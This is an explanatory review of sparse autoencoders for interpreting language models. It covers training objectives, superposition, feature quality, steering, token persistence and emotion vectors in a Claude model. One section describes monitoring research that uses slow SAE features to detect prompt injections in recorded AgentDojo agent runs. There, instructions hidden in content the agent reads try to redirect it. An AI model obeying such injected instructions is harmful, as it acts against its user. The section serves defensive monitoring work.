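# Sparse autoencoders and lasting internal states in language models: finding them, and carrying them from one model to another

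## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and read

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts people can interpret. They call each part a feature and hope it stands for a single concept, such as legal vocabulary or the apostrophe in a possessive. The technique descends from sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to model how the visual cortex represents images. In 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and a parallel project at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought SAEs to language models. By October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues had reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026).

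Besides cataloguing concepts, some researchers use SAEs to look for features that mark an internal state, meaning a measurable property of a model's activity that affects what the model does next. The term implies nothing about whether the model has experiences. These researchers ask whether such a state lasts through a conversation and whether it causes the model's statements about itself. Others try to find a feature from one model in a different model. Both projects depend on what a feature is, which the training procedure determines.

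### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each position separately.

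Each part adds its output to the list rather than overwriting it, and the running total is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the residual stream at any layer as the original token's list plus the outputs of every attention part and MLP so far. A single activation late in a text can therefore hold traces of the current word, the topic, the language and much of what came before, summed into one list. That list has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B.

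### Superposition

Reading such a list one number at a time mostly works poorly in language models, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call a single coordinate a neuron, at least in the parts of a network where coordinates have some significance of their own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers usually call this polysemanticity.

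Elhage, Hume and colleagues offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore give each concept its own direction and store far more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The drawback is interference, where an active concept also produces a little activity along nearby directions.

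"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, using a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a regular pentagon. In that arrangement, a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbouring direction and −0.81 on each of the other two. The network can remove the negative values with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and can tolerate the small positive ones if the features are sparse, meaning each is active so rarely that two seldom occur together.

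The residual stream has no special coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate a whole space of this kind, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and have the same model with different numbers in every position. The coordinates inside an MLP do have a privileged role, and Barez and colleagues cite recent findings that these wide inner layers are fairly interpretable without a dictionary. They also stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise without it, and dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where it is absent.

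### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, one might recover the set by looking for directions that can rebuild every activation using only a few at a time. An SAE does this in two steps. The activation x is a list of n numbers, and the SAE has m features, where m is commonly 16 to 64 times n.

The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active: f = ReLU(Ex + a).

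The decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths: x̂ = Df + b.

Here E and D are tables of weights and a and b are lists of offsets. Each column of D is one feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. All the features together form the dictionary. The original training objective, or loss, is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths of all active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

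1. The researchers pick a language model and one site inside it, often the residual stream after a middle layer. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.
2. They run the model over a large body of text and collect its activation at that site for every token. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 500 million tokens of web text per SAE.
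3. They fill the encoder and decoder with random starting values. The seed fixes which ones.
4. They feed in a batch of a few thousand activations, compute f, x̂ and L, and nudge E, D, a and b in the direction that lowers L.
5. They rescale every decoder direction to length 1 and go back to step 4 with the next batch.

Training took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor at the scale Korznikov and colleagues used. No one supplies a list of concepts at any point, so any meaning the features have must come from learning to rebuild activations from only a few of them at a time.

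### One activation, two descriptions

A small example shows what that pressure does. Take a space of two dimensions and a dictionary with three directions, all of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The language model produces the activation x = (1.2, 1.6). There are two simple ways to build it:

2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)

1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6)

Both reconstructions are exact, so they differ only in the penalty, which is 2λ for the single feature and (1.2 + 1.6)λ = 2.8λ for the pair. If d₃ has strength t and the other two features make up the rest, the penalty is (2.8 − 0.4t)λ, which falls steadily until t reaches 2 and only d₃ is active. A penalty that counted active features would also be lower for the single feature, because it would count one feature instead of two.

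The example also shows why the rescaling in step 5 is needed. If training could store d₃ as (6, 8), a strength of 0.2 would rebuild x just as well, and the penalty would fall to 0.2λ without any gain in sparsity.

So the one-feature description has the lower loss. Whether it is correct depends on how the language model represents its concepts, which cannot be determined from x alone. Suppose the model's later layers respond to (1, 0) as "red" and to (0, 1) as "triangle", independently. Then two concepts were present and the SAE has fused them into "red triangle", an error that *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls feature composition. If the model instead has one concept, perhaps a road sign, and stores it along (0.6, 0.8), then the single feature is right and the pair is an artefact of the axes. The activation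 and the reconstruction error are the same in both cases, so the loss cannot test whether its preference for fewer features matches how the model organises its concepts.

The assumption is safer when the directions are close to perpendicular, because classical results on dictionary learning guarantee a unique answer in that case. In the example, d₂ and d₃ are far from perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and Barez and colleagues think that strong overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. The assumption can also fail because a concept is not a direction. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle, which is one continuous feature. The loss kept falling as the SAE covered the circle with more and more narrow features, each active on its own short arc. In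 one of their simulations, a dictionary of 100 million features included only 3 million distinct ones because most of the rest were used on a single curved feature. They do not know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they also let the points vary in distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, the SAE stopped adding narrow features early.

A sparsity rule is equivalent to a statistical prior, a belief about the feature strengths held before seeing any data. *Priors in Time* (2025) finds that the prior behind two common rules treats the strengths for different samples as independent draws. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, which matters a good deal for anyone looking for lasting states.

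### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty grows with the strength of the active features as well as their number, so training makes every active feature a little too weak. In the example, the loss for the single feature at strength s is (2 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the trained SAE would give the feature a strength of 1.8 when its true strength is 2. Researchers call this shrinkage, and most of the SAE designs of 2024 were attempts to remove it.

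TopK limits the number of active features most directly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty and had the encoder keep only the k strongest features for each token, setting the others to zero. If the encoder in the example measures each direction by projecting x onto it, the three readings are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and TopK with k = 1 keeps d₃ at its full strength of 2.0. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

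A fixed k gives every token the same number of active features, although some tokens carry more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k strongest activations across a batch of n tokens, so the number of active features can vary by token. Some tokens then had a single active feature and others had more than 80. Many of the low counts came from the marker that opens a text, which carries little information. After training, the SAE instead keeps activations above one fixed threshold, so that a token's features don't depend on the rest of its batch.

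JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. In the example, a plain ReLU encoder can zero the readings of 1.2 and 1.6 on d₁ and d₂ by subtracting 1.6 from both. But for the activation (2, 0), "red" with no triangle, the same subtraction reduces the reading on d₁ from 2 to 0.4. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.6 zeroes anything up to 1.6 and leaves larger readings unchanged, so d₁ still reads 2. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) combined this with a penalty on the number of active features, regardless of their strength. Thresholds are hard to train because a tiny shift in one usually changes nothing for a given activation and so provides no gradient. The paper therefore estimates how the *average* loss would change, using the readings in a narrow window around the threshold.

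None of these designs solves the red triangle problem, because all of them still reward using few features. Larger dictionaries make it worse. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature fired on female words in general, such as "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a new Lily-only feature also carried the female meaning. Training favours this arrangement because it uses one active feature instead of two. This is called feature absorption, and it leaves the general feature with exceptions that no one would guess from its label. Feature splitting goes further, replacing the general feature entirely with features for special cases, such as commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation as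 a whole.

Their remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested dictionaries within one SAE. The first few features must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger set that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimizes the sum of the errors at every size. The general feature has to fire on "Lily" because no other feature in the smallest dictionary can. Reconstruction gets slightly worse, but absorption falls a lot. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs will learn the same features.

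According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline, and no variant performs best in all settings. The designs can also be combined. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes their training as Matryoshka training. The team says in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has lowered the priority of fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

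### Measures of quality

Researchers usually begin with two numbers. L0 is the average count of active features per token; for TopK SAEs, values from 32 to 150 are common. Explained variance compares the squared reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − average x‖²).

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means reconstruction no better than the baseline guess. Reconstruction quality trades off with sparsity, so comparing SAEs only makes sense at matched L0.

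A third measure is how much worse the language model performs when x̂ replaces x while the model runs. The score depends heavily on the baseline. Gao and colleagues put their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 and computed a fidelity of 98.2% relative to setting the activation to zero. Yet the resulting model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct is therefore not negligible, and it may contain a state that a researcher fails to find among the features.

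Dead features never fire, or almost never; Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their dictionaries were dead. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to predict the remaining reconstruction error.

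An SAE can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still miss most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations built from known features, using 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but its k, the number of features it allows to be active at once, had been set to the correct value in advance. Nobody knows the right k for a real language model, and recovery can depend heavily on it. In a different synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues, reported by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK's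 recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% as k rose from 20 to 50.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which they froze the encoder or decoder at random values, or kept the decoder directions close to their random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits. Part of each restricted SAE still learned from the data, which makes the comparison slightly less damning. But the result means that a good score on these tests cannot show that training has found the model's own concepts.

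### From strongest examples to labels

A trained feature has a direction and a column of activation strengths, but no name. To name it, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. Because there are thousands or millions of features, they use a language model to do this. In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues adopted, the model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. It then uses the description alone to predict the feature's strength on other passages. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

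The first five features in one of their dictionaries are fairly representative of the results. Among them, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11, which is worse than chance. On average, the features still scored well above single neurons, though the advantage shrank in later layers.

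Labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every "stop" still gets a high score, because it covers all the true cases and the false ones barely lower the score. Labels can also miss what a feature does when it fires weakly. Cunningham and colleagues examined a feature that fired strongly on apostrophes and weakly on other punctuation, so someone who read only the top examples would never see the other punctuation. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis, and count one that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. A label is better supported if it predicts the feature's behaviour on new passages, especially near misses, which resemble the concept but lack it. For a feature labelled "deception", near misses would include fiction about liars and honest talk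 about lying.

### Steering as a test

A label drawn from examples describes when a feature fires, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers usually test this by steering, which means changing the activation along the feature's decoder direction while the model runs and observing the output. To strengthen a feature, they add a multiple of its direction, x′ = x + c·d. To remove it, they subtract its current strength times d. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe feature, the prediction of the letter "s" fell most, as expected of a feature that helps the model write "let's" and possessives.

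In the red triangle example, steering can help test whether "red" and "triangle" are separate concepts in the model, which could not be settled from the loss. Subtracting the "red" part, 1.2 × (1, 0), from x leaves (0, 1.6). If the model then writes about a triangle of no particular colour, that favours two separate concepts. If its output becomes nonsense or does not change, the model probably did not use the "red" direction.

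Replacing x with an edited reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and that loss alone may change the output. Adding the change to the original x avoids this problem. The edited activation may still be unlike anything the model normally produces, so researchers compare it with edits of the same size in other directions and check for effects on unrelated behaviour. Barez and colleagues say that removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and the effects should match the concept without affecting others.

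Even a clear result from editing a feature can mislead. The edit may change the model's answer through a route the model did not use before the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case that Makelov and colleagues built in 2024, in which the edited direction combined a component that tracked a concept but had no connection to the output with another that could drive the output but was normally inactive. Conversely, removing a feature may have no effect because a parallel pathway does the same job. Successful steering alone also doesn't show that an SAE was needed, because steering can work without one. On a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's replies, a direction computed directly from activations, as the difference between two averages, scored 84.5, while the same approach applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted at different layers, so the gap is not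 due only to the SAE.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Papers on SAEs call features stable in three senses that have little to do with each other.

Persistence is how long a feature's signal lasts over the tokens after it fires. A standard SAE is poorly suited to measuring this because it encodes each token independently, as Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik note in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). If a feature fires on twenty tokens in a row, the encoder has detected it twenty separate times. If the feature stops firing, the model may still be carrying the information along the same direction at a strength below the threshold, or another feature may have absorbed it. Newer designs add a memory to the SAE for this reason.

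In the stricter sense, a feature is stable if it reappears when the SAE is retrained with a different seed on the same language model, site and text. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of features do, and that frequent and clear-cut features reappear more reliably than rare ones. A feature that doesn't reappear might still correspond to something in the model, but the first SAE alone is weak evidence for it.

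To transfer a feature to a second language model, researchers have to match features by the text that activates them, or fit a map between the two models' activation spaces. They cannot compare the decoder directions number by number, because the activations may have different lengths, and even when the lengths agree, the coordinates do not correspond. They then have to show that the matched feature has the same meaning and the same effect under steering. Barez and colleagues find fair support for the claim that separately trained models arrive at similar computations, and less for the stronger claim that their internal representations converge.

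An apostrophe feature could reappear with every seed and in every model, yet never stay active for more than one token. A feature for French text might stay active for a whole page in one SAE, while a second SAE, trained on the same activations, splits it into separate features for French articles, verbs and names that turn on and off from word to word. The language model's internal state would be the same in both cases.

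## Features that last across tokens: the Persistent SAE experiments

Luo and colleagues built the Persistent SAE to add the memory that ordinary SAEs lack. Each of its features has its own learned rate of forgetting. Before building it, they checked whether ordinary SAE features leave a trace in the model after they fire.

### The trace an ordinary feature leaves

They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with text from the Pile, a large public collection of English documents. For each feature they measured how far the activation x points along the feature's decoder direction d at every token, p = d·x. They defined the feature's persistence at a lag of τ tokens as

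R(τ) = (average p, τ tokens after the feature fires − overall average p) / (average p where the feature fires − overall average p).

Suppose p averages 2 over all tokens, 10 where the feature fires, and 6 at the position sixteen tokens later. Then R(16) = (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5, so half of the rise remains. This can happen without the feature firing again, because R also includes signal too weak to pass the encoder's threshold.

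As a control, Luo and colleagues joined sentences from different documents, never placing two from the same document side by side, so that each sentence made sense but the passage did not. In real documents, the median R fell slowly and stayed clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest lag they tested. In the shuffled text, it reached roughly zero well before that. They fitted power laws to both declines and found exponents of about 0.32 for real documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for shuffled ones. At lag 512, a curve with an exponent of 0.32 keeps about 14% of its lag-1 value, while one with an exponent in the shuffled range keeps less than 0.5%.

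The control also suggests that much of the long trace in real documents may come from later sentences on the same subject, which raise the same direction again, rather than from memory. In the shuffled text, the trace disappears once the text moves on, even though the earlier sentence is still in the model's context, where attention can reach it. R can't distinguish this explanation from another possibility, that the model keeps information only while it is useful, in which case shuffling would remove a real memory too.

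Luo and colleagues then tested whether past activations help reconstruct later ones. They took an ordinary SAE's reconstruction of one token's activation and added the feature strengths from τ tokens earlier, each multiplied by a fitted weight. With the BatchTopK SAE on Pythia, this removed 0.89% of the reconstruction error at a lag of one token and 0.22% at 32 tokens. On Gemma, the reduction was about 0.40% at one token and 0.02% at 16. Past activations from shuffled text gave no improvement, so the effect seems real, though it is tiny.

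Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found a similar result with a different measure. They counted the consecutive tokens on which ordinary SAE features fire in five language models. These runs generally grew longer in deeper layers. The growth largely vanished when they shuffled the token positions, so frequent firing alone does not explain it. Removing one long-lasting feature from the tokens of a run lowered the similarity between the run's activations by 3 to 13%, compared with less than 1% for a feature that fired at the start of the run but did not last.

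### One rate of forgetting per feature

At each token, the encoder of a Persistent SAE computes feature strengths a_t, of which about 20 are above zero. Each feature then updates a running value h:

h_t = λh_(t−1) + (1 − λ)a_t

The decoder rebuilds the activation from h instead of a. Each feature has its own λ, between 0 and 0.999, and training raises it if carrying the feature forward reduces the reconstruction error.

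A slow feature is a running average, so a single firing changes it only a little. If a feature with λ = 0.9 fires once at strength 10, h rises to only 1, then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. If it fires at strength 10 on every token, h climbs towards 10.

The half-life is the number of tokens n it takes h to fall by half if the feature does not fire again. Solving λⁿ = 1/2 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln λ.

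| λ | Half-life in tokens | Left after 350 tokens | Where this value occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.3 | practically nothing | median feature, Pythia-160M |
| 0.44 | 0.8 | practically nothing | 95th percentile, Pythia-160M |
| 0.5 | 1 | practically nothing | starting value in training |
| 0.70 | 2 | practically nothing | slowest published example, Pythia-160M |
| 0.92 | 8 | less than a trillionth | slowest published example, Gemma-2-2B |
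| 0.99 | 69 | 3% | for comparison |
| 0.999 | 693 | 70% | upper limit of the design |

So at least 95% of the Pythia-160M features lose more than half of h by the next token. Features decay somewhat more slowly in larger models, but even in Pythia-12B the 95th percentile of λ is only 0.62, a half-life of about a token and a half. When Luo and colleagues lengthened the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens on Pythia-160M, the median λ rose only from 0.12 to 0.15.

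These half-lives are much shorter than a trace that lasts for hundreds of tokens because λ depends on what helps to rebuild the *current* activation. For most features, the current token helps more than an average of old ones, and if the information is still there, the encoder can detect it again. Features with a higher λ had a higher R at every lag, so λ ranks features sensibly even though it greatly understates how long their traces last.

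### What fast and slow features respond to

Luo and colleagues call the 1% of features with the highest λ slow and the lower half fast. Adding memory reduces reconstruction quality only slightly. The Persistent SAE explained 93% of the variance on Pythia and 73% on Gemma, about the same as BatchTopK. Its decoder reads about 500 non-zero values per token instead of 20, which could give it an advantage, although most of these are small values left over from earlier tokens. With only the 20 largest values, it still explained 92% and 69%, against 93% and 72% for BatchTopK.

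Fast features mostly respond to specific strings, such as "function" in JavaScript code or the SQL command for creating a table. Their automatic interpretability scores averaged 0.93 on Pythia and 0.89 on Gemma, compared with 0.84 and 0.79 for slow features. The test may slightly underrate slow features because it scores a, the firing on individual tokens, rather than the accumulated h.

The published slow features are mostly about topics, such as cosmology, population studies of cancer, and experiences of ethnic discrimination. One Gemma feature, with λ = 0.77, is labeled "expressions of self-acceptance and emotional support in personal growth narratives". Its published example is a writer's remark about having learned to be themselves, so the label describes the text the model is reading, not an emotional state of the model.

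Slow features change smoothly from token to token because of the averaging. Luo and colleagues scored each feature by its largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation. For slow features, the averaged value h scored 0.05 on Pythia and 0.03 on Gemma, compared with 0.14 to 0.15 for features from an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The underlying value a scored 0.21 and 0.26, so it is less smooth than the BatchTopK features.

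### Tracking the subject of a text

The Persistent SAE experiments used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, to test what the accumulated values contain. Segments from five of these subjects were spliced together, and a simple classifier, called a probe, was trained on labelled examples to identify the current subject at each token. The probe's score is its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

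On Gemma, the slowest 0.5% of features (about 82) reached 0.79, compared with 0.54 for a random 0.5% and 0.83 for the whole dictionary. Ranking features by λ therefore picks out a small set that tracks the subject, without subject labels.

Here too, most of the separation between subjects comes from the averaging. In one text spliced from four subjects, the cosine similarity between h values of slow features was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. For the a values of the same features, the gap was 0.03. Averaging the features of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, with λ = 0.9 for all of them, gave an AUC of 0.91, higher than that of the full Persistent SAE. But the averaged features explained only 25% of the variance, or 33% with a refitted decoder, and offered no way to pick out a small informative set.

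Each time the subject changed, h moved away from the old subject and towards the new one. That is useful for tracking topics, but a state that lasts through a conversation would have to persist when the subject changes.

### A warning signal after 350 tokens

The monitoring study comes closer to testing this. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. The agent may act on it hundreds of tokens later, so a monitor needs a signal that lasts that long.

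Luo and colleagues used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test environment with banking, travel and office tasks, in which the agent was built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They kept only failed attacks, because otherwise a monitor could succeed by detecting a fraudulent transfer instead of the injection. They then ran the transcripts through Gemma-2-2B, fitted a probe at the last token of the untrusted text, and applied it unchanged at points up to 350 tokens later.

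At the last token of the untrusted text, fast features and ordinary SAEs detected injections best, but further on their accuracy fell towards chance. The slow features kept a clearer signal at longer distances. In a second experiment, the researchers asked Gemma whether the transcript contained an injection and pushed its activation along a direction built from the probe's main features. The slow-feature direction moved Gemma's answer the most, and in the expected way at every distance. This shows that the answer is sensitive to the direction, but not that the direction had carried information about the injection through 350 tokens of text. Since Gemma was only an outside reader, the result also isn't evidence about the Llama agent's own activations.

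In the meantime, the signal may have been in the SAE's own memory, h, which the language model has no access to. A feature with λ = 0.999 would keep 70% of its value after 350 tokens even if Gemma's activations no longer held anything about the injection. A probe on h would then detect a state that the language model does not have.

At the published values of λ, though, carried memory can't explain much. To keep even 1% of its value over 350 tokens, a feature needs a λ of about 0.987, and the slowest published Gemma example has 0.92. Training also didn't directly reward remembering anything for longer than 256 tokens, because h restarted at zero with each 256-token sequence. A few of the 164 slow features may be much slower than the published ones. If not, the slow features must have fired again after the injection. Luo and colleagues suggest that both carried memory and renewed firing contribute.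 Resetting h to zero right after the injection, or fitting the probe to a instead of h, could test this, but their comparison includes neither.

Renewed firing is the more interesting possibility because it would have to come from Gemma's activations. But the slow features could simply be responding to new text about the injection. An agent that ignores an injection may still comment on it, and leaving out successful attacks does not remove those comments.

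### Deciding in advance what should last

Temporal SAEs avoid the memory problem because, after training, they encode each token separately. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves 20% of the features for high-level content and uses the other 80% to reconstruct whatever remains. An added loss term pushes the high-level features to be similar on neighbouring tokens and different on tokens from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, these features could minimise the term by never changing.

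The resulting features indicated a text's subject better than ordinary SAE features did, and reconstruction was similar. In a text spliced from a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, most of the top features switched on or off at the boundaries, but some kept firing in later, unrelated sections. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may be retaining past context. The SAE has no memory that could produce this, so it may be the best hint in any of these experiments of something that outlasts its topic. But it is only a hint, because they don't report how many features did this, and they had trained the high-level features not to change between neighbouring tokens.

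The drawback is that the researcher decides how many features should last, and over what distance. On Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so instead of its immediate neighbour. Probes then became 11 percentage points more accurate at identifying which question a token came from, and 10 points less accurate at identifying its part of speech. Luo and colleagues also found that R did not clearly separate the high-level group from the low-level one. On Pythia, they measured larger jumps in the high-level group (0.18) than in the low-level group (0.11), whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported smaller ones (0.09 and 0.17). The two papers' results agree on Gemma.

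*Priors in Time* splits each activation into two parts. An attention module predicts as much as it can from earlier activations, and sparse features encode the rest. It uses this split because the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. The predictable part followed the events of a story and separated the user's words from the assistant's in chats, both of which ordinary SAEs did poorly. But this part is hard to interpret. In the version that Luo and colleagues trained, thousands of its entries were active at once, so we can tell from it that something lasts, but not what. Their version also explained less variance on Gemma than the Persistent SAE, 62% against 73%. *Priors in Time*, which used twice as much training data, found the method about level with ordinary SAEs.

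The Persistent SAE assumes less in advance than either of the other methods, but it still assumes that each feature fades exponentially, at the same rate in every context.

### Telling a state from a topic

A topic is an internal state in the broad sense, since a model that represents "cosmology" will write differently because of it. But if someone claims that a lasting state lies behind what a model says about itself, that state should remain after the surrounding text stops evoking it.

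A feature can look persistent even when the model carries no lasting internal state. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut documents into neighbouring passages and ran the language model on each one separately, so that it could carry nothing from one to the next. They then compared how often a feature fired in both neighbours with how often it fired in both of two passages from different documents. Some features fired in both neighbours more often than chance would predict, which only what the two passages' text has in common can explain. For longer texts, running the model on the late passage alone provides a similar baseline, because it shows how much of the feature's activity remains without the earlier text.

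Gaps in a feature's activity do not rule out a lasting state either. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) note that conceptual features often fire at scattered positions, so they trained SAEs on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. In one example, a turn-averaged SAE revealed that an answer was wrong, while an ordinary SAE found only features for digits and numerical reasoning. But an average cannot distinguish a steady signal from a few strong bursts.

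A better test would keep the later text fixed and change only what came before. In one conversation the user insults the model, and in another the user thanks it. Both then continue with the same several hundred tokens about tax forms, including the same replies. If a feature still differs between the two conversations during the tax forms, the difference must come from the earlier exchange. Reading a rather than h ensures that the SAE's memory cannot produce the difference. As a second check, the model could read a news article about insults before the tax forms. A topic feature should fire on the article and stop during the tax forms. A feature that marks a lasting effect of being insulted should not fire on the article, but should fire during the tax forms after the user has insulted the model. It might instead stop firing and return only when the user mentions the insult again, which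 would fit the finding that emotion representations in Claude models do not persist.

To test whether the difference matters, the researcher would remove the feature's direction only during the tax forms, let the model write the next reply, and see whether the two conversations still lead to different replies.

Even a positive result would not show how the information reached the later tokens. A transformer can attend to the insult at every new token without storing anything in between, whereas a recurrent model such as Mamba has to carry the information forward in a fixed-size memory. One could test this in a transformer by blocking attention to the insult from some point in the tax forms onwards. If the feature remains active after that point, the tokens in between must have held a copy of the information.

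## Emotion representations in Claude models

Emotions are a natural place to look for a lasting state, since a person's mood usually outlasts the event that caused it and affects what they say about other things. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words and influence the model's choices. They found no evidence of an emotional state that stays active from token to token.

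### Making an emotion vector

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm", "desperate" and "brooding". Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories for each word on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all, under an instruction never to use the word itself or a direct synonym. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If m_e is the average over all stories for one emotion and m is the average over all emotions, the vector for that emotion is

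v_e = m_e − m.

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The researchers also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which the activations varied, and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

The emotion vectors are averaged directions, not SAE features. The method uses no dictionary or sparsity constraint, and the researchers chose all 171 concepts in advance. Because an emotion vector has no threshold, projecting an activation onto it gives a reading at every token, so a weak signal does not disappear as it can in an SAE. But the vector also picks up anything else that sets its stories apart from the others. The desperation vector, for example, includes the kind of trouble that desperate characters get into.

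The readings respond to more than emotional vocabulary. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives the example of a user who has taken Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose in the prompt increases to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" reading just before the model's reply rises and the "calm" reading falls.

The emotion vectors differ most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant, and their positions on it correlate at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, or pleasantness. Positions on a second axis correlate at 0.66 with arousal, the intensity of an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, because a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same pattern.

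### Effects on preferences and behaviour

To test whether the vectors influence the model's stated preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities and asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between the two in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They used the choices to calculate an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Forced choices like these are easier to interpret than numeric self-ratings of wellbeing.

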